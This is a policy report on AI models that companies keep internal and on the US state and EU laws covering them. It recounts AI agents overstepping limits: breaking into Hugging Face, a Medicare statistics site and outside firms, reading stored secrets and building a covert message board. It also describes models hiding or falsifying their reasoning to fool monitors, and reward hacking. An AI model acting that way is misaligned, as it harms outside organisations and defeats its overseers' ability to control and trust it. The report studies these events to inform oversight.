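Hugging Face's discovery had a large effect on what came out later. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, and Irregular alerted Google in late July, also after the admission. OpenAI's own security alert on 19 July might have led it to Hugging Face anyway, but it is less clear that the other companies would have investigated. Their victims were unlikely to report the intrusions, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the one affecting it.

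The Medicare case took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got past the blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, but took another 29 days to email the agency that runs the site. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a total of 84 days rather than 83 because it counts from the American date.

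OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company had billions of runs to review, far more than Anthropic, so some delay was reasonable. But its email described a specific flaw on a specific government server, and the agency could have started working on the flaw while OpenAI finished checking.

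OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the site offline on 15 September. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The prime minister's office heard about the breach the next day. The government later complained that OpenAI had been slow, but it had also wanted a say in when the public found out. These details come from documents that the government released on 23 November at the request of an Australian senator, Fatima Payman.

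In May, one of Google's Gemini models guessed a password to enter one company's network and used login details it found online to enter two others. Google notified the companies and the authorities but did not plan to tell the public, and it confirmed the incident only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. According to the Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google's reasoning was that the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and rewards them for finding any. But these companies had not invited Google's model, which attacked them by mistake.

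OpenAI had also stayed silent about agents that took over a German-language wiki and other websites until Reuters reported the takeovers around the start of September. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour, along with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks.

Under this framework, OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Cases that affect someone outside the company go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have the loosest deadline. Some delay makes sense while attackers could still use the flaw, but the Medicare site had gone offline the day before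 OpenAI published its framework.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

Some OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with others, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

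In early July the agents' activity crashed the software they were using as a message board. The security team rebuilt it, which deleted the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading the repair didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. By 8 July the agents had built another.

One team therefore had information that another team needed, even though the company had every reason to share it internally. Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that outsiders would struggle to see what a company's internal models were doing. The events of summer 2026 suggest that many people inside the company may struggle to see this too.

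OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They published their 91-page report on 26 August. METR had only partial access to the company's data. The week they examined includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May and June, the Medicare breach, or 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the events outside that week.

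In that account, OpenAI admitted that it could have responded earlier and that the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool it used to monitor its own security. These embarrassing admissions show that OpenAI was not trying to hide everything, but readers cannot tell what it left out because they don't have the records it used to write the report.

METR should have more freedom in its review of Anthropic's cases. According to Mint, Anthropic said it would let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. State investigators can choose which dates to examine without a company's permission, but they usually start only after someone has been harmed.

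### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model that the public could not use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Software checks that each step of the proof follows from the steps before it, and anyone can repeat this check without trusting OpenAI or its model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the manuscript claims to prove, since the software can correctly verify a proof of a slightly different and much easier statement. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

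Readers can't tell much about the model's reliability from the 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems it tried. If it tried 1,000, it produced a manuscript for 72 percent of them, but if it tried 100,000, it did so for only 0.7 percent. Both rates would be remarkable, but only the first would suggest that a mathematician could give the model a new problem and expect an answer. An outsider with access to the model could choose 50 unsolved problems in advance and count how many it solves, which nobody can do from a collection of finished papers.

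In November a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would explain much about how prime numbers are distributed. Mills reports that he used an unreleased research version of Claude. *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker on 24 November, names him as Levent Alpöge and dates the presentation to the previous week.

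Press accounts of the Riemann proof describe a presentation but do not report a completed independent review, so for now it is safer to call it a claimed proof. Mathematicians may need a long time to check a proof of this importance. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but reviewers found a serious gap that he did not repair until 1994.

Mathematicians can check the proof without access to Claude, but finding out how much of the work Claude did is harder. The model might have supplied the main idea or worked through calculations for someone who already had it, and a finished proof can look the same either way. Testing a public model on the same problem would not help much once the solution is online, because the model could repeat what it had read.

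These results are therefore suggestive but imprecise evidence of a large capability gap between internal and public models. They also show how the public can benefit from a model it can't use, since anyone may build on a published theorem. A company has little to lose by publishing a proof, because proofs are hard to sell and publishing them earns prestige. It would have more reason to withhold a better chip design or a promising drug, and outsiders might never learn that its model had found one.

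### Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Argon

By autumn, the leading companies were withholding whole models or parts of them, for different reasons. On 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety rules, and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). It began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

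OpenAI also described Astra as its best-behaved model so far. On one of OpenAI's own tests of safe computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In tests of whether it could evade oversight, Astra began to recognise when researchers were watching and adjusted its explanations to suit them. OpenAI said Astra still had trouble hiding its reasoning during complex tasks.

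The true figure could be higher than 3.4 percent, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. OpenAI released Astra, so outside researchers can at least look for bad behaviour there.

They cannot do this with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it at its developer conference but cancelled the day before, Xataka reports. In internal tests, the model continued working beyond its instructions without asking the user, and interacted with outside tools and services while doing so. OpenAI dropped it as a product for the time being but kept it for research. The series continued, as the training figures OpenAI published in November include GPT-6.2 and a later internal model.

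Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and first offered it to selected security workers through its Fairwind programme. It said paying customers, including subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, would get the model after it passed more safety tests. The Argon results available at launch came from Google, and few outsiders had enough access to confirm them.

Restricting access makes more sense for Astra's hacking skills and for Argon than for GPT-6.1 Astra. Vetting users helps prevent misuse, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it exceeded its instructions, which it could do as easily for an honest employee as for a criminal.

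Xataka compares the new pattern to how companies release drugs, with staged trials and controlled access. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because a drug company must show its trial results to a regulator that can refuse approval, while Google decides for itself when Argon has passed.

Commercial motives may also play a part. OpenAI said around this time that it had broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed it partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. Mozilla reported in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the companies' calls for a slower pace was suspicious, because cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them, though she also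 thought their safety concerns were genuine.

### The proposal never to release

On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models were much more powerful than anything on the market, and that staff had found them difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

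The sources described two technical problems. One comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many approaches to a task and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models are better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, including ways around their safety rules. If the test doesn't detect this, training reinforces the behavior. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found something similar. Agents had sometimes received rewards after exploiting flaws in their test environment.

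The other problem concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers read it, or have another model read it, to catch dangerous plans early. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a false explanation to satisfy whoever is monitoring them.

People inside and outside the companies were debating how to respond. One option was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Another, which Business Today also describes, was to offer outsiders narrow products for business, science or mathematics without giving them the full model. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models, while some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem.

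An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had delayed the first phase of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company said whether it would keep its best models internal permanently.

The article's sources are unnamed, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Alarmed employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But OpenAI had publicly reported milder versions of some of the same problems, including Astra's altered explanations, and had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions. The claim that some internal models are hard to control is therefore better supported than the claim that many employees think nobody should release them.

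Some of the employees accused their own executives of losing touch with the risks, and a company earns nothing from a model it can't sell. Both are reasons to doubt that the warnings were marketing, although "too powerful to release" is also a boast. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and they fell below their original price for the first time in trading before the market opened on the day of the article, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though this does not prove that the article caused the fall.

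Two Democratic lawmakers responded within a day. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for oversight of the companies and said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Casar's idea would address the article's main weakness, because a congressional hearing could get employees to speak under their own names and answer questions.

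Others wanted to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that a Democratic congresswoman had called for a ban on artificial superintelligence and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 20 years in prison for anyone caught developing it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but dismissed the fears as a distraction. The Tennessee Holler, an online news outlet, asked why companies should keep power and funding for models they consider too dangerous to release.

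### Whether internal use is the safe choice

Keeping a model internal makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but the incidents of 2026 involved a different danger, that a model does harm without anyone asking it to. They support Anthropic's statement that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal and would have stayed that way. OpenAI had given it weaker safeguards than a public product to measure what it could do, and Anthropic had removed safeguards from its models for the same reason. Anthropic said the protections on its public models would have blocked its models' actions in these incidents.

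The Medicare case is the best evidence that the problem extends to ordinary work and isn't limited to hacking tests, in which developers had told models to break into things. OpenAI had asked the agent to look up information about medical spending, and the agent broke into a government website to get it. A company that kept its best models for internal use would give them ordinary research tasks like this every day, so better isolation during hacking tests might not solve most of the problem.

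A stronger defence of internal use is that it limits how often things can go wrong. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs a day would produce about 43 break-ins daily. This figure is only illustrative, because few customers ask for help with a hacking test, public models have more safeguards, and Anthropic's review missed at least one case. But releasing a badly behaved model to millions of people would probably cause more incidents than letting a few thousand employees use it, unless the public safeguards worked very well.

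That advantage shrinks if companies use internal models more heavily. An employee can set hundreds of agents to work at once, and the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents acting together. Internal agents may also get into sensitive company systems, as OpenAI's did in July, and one incident there could do more damage than many in a public chatbot.

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. This went further than not releasing the model, and suggests that a company that cannot control a model needs to limit its own use of it as well.

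If a company sold only narrow products, such as verified proofs or the results of drug research, much of the internal danger would remain. Customers couldn't give the model instructions, which would make misuse harder, but the company's own staff would still run the full model. The sales would also bring in money, so the company could afford to withhold the model for longer. The public would benefit more than if the model were used only internally, but a few people inside the company would still decide which problems the model worked on and what it could do.

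Stopping training is the only option in the debate that would prevent a more dangerous model from being created. It would not affect models that companies already have. Because a company that stopped alone could soon fall behind its rivals, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits two days before Mills's article appeared. Until developers accept such limits, a company that considers a model too dangerous to release must still decide whether its own staff should use it.

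## Laws that reach a model before its release, 2025 to 2028

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California had a law in force that covered how developers use their unreleased models. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States still had no broad federal law, and President Trump's June order was voluntary. The European Union had its own rules.

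These laws require much less of a company for a model it keeps than for one it sells. Kwon and Casper, who compared most of the laws in January 2026, found three gaps. The laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover. They require checks at fixed moments, although internal models keep changing. And regulators have no independent way to find out which internal models exist.

### Why rules for products miss internal models

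Product-safety law usually assumes that a company finishes a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers using it, so the moment of sale is a sensible time to check it. But a developer may use a model internally for risky and valuable work for months without releasing it to customers, and may keep changing it throughout.

In California and New York, a developer must publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, meaning it makes the model available to someone outside the company. Large developers must also explain how they review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines how much use is extensive, and Illinois later copied the word without defining it. If ten researchers try a model in March and it runs half the company's experiments by June, there may be no particular day when its use became extensive.

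Kwon and Casper describe two ways to define more clearly when a law applies to an unreleased model. The law could apply once a company relies on the model for important work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. This targets the right cases, but regulators would depend on the company's description of what the model does. Alternatively, the law could apply once the model has used a certain amount of computation. That is easier to measure, but it could cover heavy use for harmless tasks and miss light use for dangerous ones.

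Internal models can also change a lot between checks, because no customer needs them to stay the same. Engineers may retrain a model on the company's code, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. California and New York let each company define which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are to reassess a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their safety case has been "materially undermined", which also leaves the judgment to the developer. A long series of small changes may never meet either standard. If a model improved at a task by 1 percent a day, no single day's change would look important, but after 90 days the model would be about 2.4 times as good.

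The lack of information is probably the hardest gap to close, because regulators usually learn about internal models only from the developer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, but officials could not make that request to a company they did not know was covered. The bill's ban on releasing models that break its rules would also have no effect on a model the company never meant to release.

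Regulators in some other industries get information earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site at power stations, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

### What three states require

The three state laws share most of their wording. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

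All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Each company therefore writes many of the rules it has to follow. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

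| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency, and the attorney general for incidents |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts |
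| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must large developers register? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for staff who report danger | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | Voluntary | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duty to send officials summaries of risk from internal use is the one aimed most directly at withheld models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York's version matches California's, though New York's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months and California's need not. Officials in all three states receive a summary without the underlying test results, and no one else can request it under public-records laws. The duty covers "any assessment"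 of the risk, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to send.

California and New York both let officials pass incident reports on to other parts of government. Kwon and Casper say this of reports in general, but only New York's act expressly lets officials pass on the internal-use summaries too. California's act requires the state's emergency office to restrict those summaries to staff with a "specific need to know". A California legislator who wants to learn what companies do with their internal models may therefore have no way to see the summaries.

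SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees, called "covered employees", who report that the company is breaking the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

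However, "covered employee" means someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who only uses the model may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may still help. The employee is also protected only when reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with suitable authority. These provisions don't cover talking to a journalist, so they would not have protected the employees who spoke to Mills.

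### Incidents that fall outside the reporting rules

The deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours apply only to a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds. Three require serious consequences: death or injury from access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

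The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it was the fourth kind of incident. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would escape OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for tests may not apply. But it is debatable whether the agents "deceived" OpenAI when they exploited flaws in its software, and whether the escape showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If the attack qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August, 15 days after it traced the attack, to tell California, though it told the public much sooner.

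The Medicare breach was even less likely to count as a reportable incident, because the agent got past a government website's controls, not its developer's. New York's shorter deadline therefore probably would not have sped up OpenAI's warning. The laws require fast reports of disasters, but the incidents of 2026 were mostly signs of what might happen later.

### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire one every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.

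The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, so officials might not learn everything the auditor found.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its legal duties, including its own framework, which is different from checking whether a model is safe. Suppose a company's framework requires three employees to review each internal model before wide use. The auditor can confirm that they did so, but the company may still pass even if three employees are too few or they ask the wrong questions.

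The audits put part of Kwon and Casper's comparison out of date. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no independent check on what developers told California or New York. Neither state has required one since, but a company that operates in both and in Illinois will have an auditor who must check, among other things, that it sent Illinois its internal-use summaries. New York's final act also lets its office consider further reporting requirements without a new law, so the office might eventually ask for more than summaries. Kwon and Casper are still right that New York's act doesn't protect staff.

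In September 2026 California added two laws on outside assessment. According to the California State Senate, SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a voluntary scheme under which "independent verification organizations" will assess AI systems and models. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A developer that doesn't want anyone to assess a withheld model can stay out of the voluntary scheme. The registry may still be useful in Illinois, where several large companies will need qualified auditors at about the same time.

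### How the EU treats internal use

The EU's AI Act applies to internal use less directly. It covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment in the EU, but its duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that come before its rules. Under that recital, a model counts as being on the market when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. A model that researchers use for real work nearly always needs tools and connections to other software, so most internal models used in the EU would probably be covered.

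The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers a model built to study deception, for example, but not one that speeds up commercial AI development. They say the boundaries of these rules are untested, so a developer could still argue that the second kind of model is exempt.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the Act, agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release it. Kwon and Casper say that for an internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because a detailed report on each model is due only when the company places that model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed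 report should be due as well. Developers have a reason to prefer the narrower reading, since it would exempt their internal models from the detailed report.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires some public disclosures where the EU requires developers to report to regulators.

### One withheld model under each law

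Suppose a company finishes a model in March 2028, when all these laws will be in force. Its researchers use the model heavily for six months to speed up their work. In September the company gives the model to one American defence agency, and never sells it to anyone. The company has offices in all three states and in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice, and is large enough for every duty to apply.

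| Law | What the company must report | To whom and when | Will the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three states | Summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | The state offices, around June and September | No |
| All three states | A transparency report on the model | On its own website, by the time the agency starts using the model | Yes, with redactions, and perhaps not at all if a federal contract forbids it |
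| All three states | Any critical safety incident | The state offices, within 15 days in California and 72 hours elsewhere | Only as part of anonymous yearly figures |
| Illinois | The auditor's report on compliance | On its own website and to the state, within 30 days of receiving it | Yes, with redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Its safety framework, serious incidents and perhaps a detailed report on the model | EU regulators, on dates that depend on when internal use counts as release | Regulators receive these, not the public |
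| California's SB 813 | Nothing, unless it volunteers for an assessment | Nobody | No |

In March, the company does not have to tell the public or any state that this model exists. New York will already have the company's registration, but that identifies the company and its owners, not its models. State officials may first hear about the model in the June summary, after researchers have used it for three months.

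The September handover counts as a deployment under the state laws, because one outside user is enough. The company must now publish the model's intended uses, a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and how much outsiders helped with them. It doesn't have to name the agency. It must also list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, but a term for a single customer is arguably not generally applicable, so readers may not learn that the agency got looser rules than anyone else would.

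A company can redact information from its report to protect trade secrets or national security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, unless saying so would reveal the secret. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a defence agency insists on a contract that keeps a model's existence secret, the public may never see a report on that model under SB 53. New York's act has no such clause, but its national security exception might allow a company to redact almost everything in its report.

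If the agency wants the model mainly to evaluate it, the handover is not a deployment and the company does not have to publish a transparency report. Testing by CAISI would normally count as evaluation. A defence agency's year-long trial of a model on real work would be harder to classify, and the company would be the first to judge whether it was evaluation or deployment.

If the company had never shared the model, the main public document would be the redacted Illinois audit, which might not mention the model. These laws require far more public disclosure for a model with one customer than for one used only inside the company, even if the internal model is more capable and thousands of employees use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. SB 53 counts that as deployment, so Anthropic had to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card.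 SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a report for the internal research model that did most of the hacking in July.

### Catastrophic risk and concentration of power

The state laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

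Most of the ways to gain power that Stix et al. and Davidson et al. described do not fit this definition. An executive could use a withheld model to predict opponents' behavior and plan a campaign against them without causing any single incident on that scale. The definition might cover plotters who hijacked military robots and killed more than 50 people, but it probably would not cover a bloodless coup with the same robots. A model with a secret loyalty might count as having escaped its user's control, but only if it could cause deaths or damage on that scale.

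All three laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer would not have to treat the legal surveillance that Amodei warned the Pentagon about as a catastrophic risk, however harmful.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a developer to explain how it chooses who gets access to a model. Neither do the Illinois rules on frameworks, audits, transparency reports and incidents, or the EU duties that Kwon and Casper describe. Anthropic could therefore pick JPMorganChase as the only bank among its named partners without explaining why it had not picked another. A hospital that a developer turned down could not use these rules to find out why.

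Of the measures in these laws, New York's register comes closest to identifying who holds power over a model. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded developer must name only those who own at least half, and it may have no such owner.

Rules aimed at catastrophes could still limit power indirectly. Summaries at least give someone outside the company a chance to learn what it is doing, and the Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail. An executive who wanted to use a model secretly would have to worry that an auditor or a covered employee might notice. But the auditor would be looking for breaches of the company's safety duties, and SB 53 might not protect an employee who reported the executive for misusing the model for political ends.

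### Penalties and enforcement

Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. New York's act also gives this power to the attorney general and does not let private citizens sue. New York's office can separately fine developers that fail to register $1,000 a day. The attorney general is also the sole enforcer in Illinois, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

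These penalties are small for the companies most likely to withhold a frontier model. Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026 was about $14 billion, or roughly $1.6 million an hour. California's maximum penalty for a violation equals less than 40 minutes of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals about two hours. The total harm to a company might be greater, because it could commit several violations at once and a lawsuit would embarrass it. Kwon and Casper mention fines that rise with revenue, or a ban on releasing new models until the company complies with the rules for internal ones. A developer would probably worry more about the ban.

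Detecting violations is a larger problem for regulators. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials who receive only a summary have little chance of recognising one. A company also has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and reasonably believed it. Until the Illinois audits start, officials will mostly have to rely on employees to report violations.

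Enforcement has begun slowly. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in 2026. The EU has made requests for information, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into AI developers, but neither step is a finding that a company broke the law. The FTC enforces general competition and consumer protection laws, so it can investigate conduct that the state AI laws do not cover. Alabama's attorney general likewise did not need a frontier AI law to subpoena OpenAI.

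### Secrecy, cost and overlapping rules

Developers worry that reports about internal models will reveal trade secrets. Rivals could learn from a description of how a company trains its best model or what the model can do, and a government office that collected these descriptions would be an attractive target for hackers. Kwon and Casper accept that these concerns are legitimate but reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drugs already handle valuable secrets without publishing them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those regulators have had decades to build secure facilities and hire specialists, whereas California has given this work to its emergency services office.

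The state laws already allow considerable secrecy. California's legislators found that publishing incident reports or internal-use assessments could endanger the public, and exempted both from public-records requests. Illinois changed its bill after Anthropic and others raised concerns. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and added protection for proprietary information. A developer can now make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. This makes leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes or copies may struggle to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

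The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold a report from the public than from a regulator, and it is a weak reason to withhold simple facts such as how many internal models a company uses.

The other objection is that compliance is expensive and takes engineers' time away from research. A rule that treated every experiment as a deployment could also discourage useful work. Kwon and Casper reply that developers already run safety checks on the models they sell and could apply the same checks to comparable internal ones. The revenue threshold also spares small companies the most expensive duties. If an audit cost $2 million, an invented but not especially low figure, that would be 0.4 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that had to pay for one. Illinois lawmakers also gave companies more time by moving the start from 2027 to 2028.

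Complying with several slightly different laws raises costs, but lawyers disagree about how much the laws differ. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as largely harmonised and, in practice, a national standard. The laws' shared definitions and nearly identical frameworks support the second view. Where they differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest requirement, for example by reporting every critical safety incident within 72 hours.

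If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as those of California and New York, each state can let developers follow the federal rules instead. Cooley points out that New York would still require a copy of each report, whereas California's SB 53 allows for federal rules under which the state receives nothing. If a developer reported only to federal officials, California would depend on them to learn of an incident at a company based in the state.

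## Proposals for outside checks on the decision to withhold

US state laws require large developers to report on the risks of their internal models, but no developer has to justify keeping a model from the public or choosing one partner over another. Since 2025, researchers, companies and the White House have proposed other checks. Some would place outsiders in the companies, while others would share a withheld capability more widely or limit what companies may build.

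### Oversight boards, shared access and audits

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that companies write a system card before their staff start using a highly capable model, and share it with selected employees and government agencies. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through monitoring software and human review. Staff would get only the access they needed, and companies would prepare emergency plans with governments.

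These measures mainly address the loss of scrutiny. A board that could refuse a chief executive's request for an unmonitored model would also make it harder to seize power. But Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to the companies, and a board is a weak check on a chief executive who can dismiss it. Officials would learn about withheld models from the confidential reports, but the public would not. Under the proposal, companies could also give the government this information in exchange for energy and better security. That would give companies a reason to take part, but it would also tie them more closely to the government.

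In the same month, Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, recommended sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent parties. A developer with a model that was unusually good at hacking might give it to a civilian cybersecurity agency, a rival's security team and auditors who report to the legislature. Each could then look for flaws that the others might exploit, and no group would have exclusive access.

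Sharing a withheld model with several recipients does little about the capability gap, because the public would still be unable to use the model. It works against concentration of power only if the recipients are independent. If the president can dismiss the heads of three agencies that receive a model, sharing it with all three gives no protection from the president. Each extra recipient also makes theft more likely, as is true of Project Glasswing's partners.

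*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their internal models, security and decision-making. Auditors would see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. The paper ranks audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4.

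Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So even a good audit today could miss a model that a company deliberately hid.

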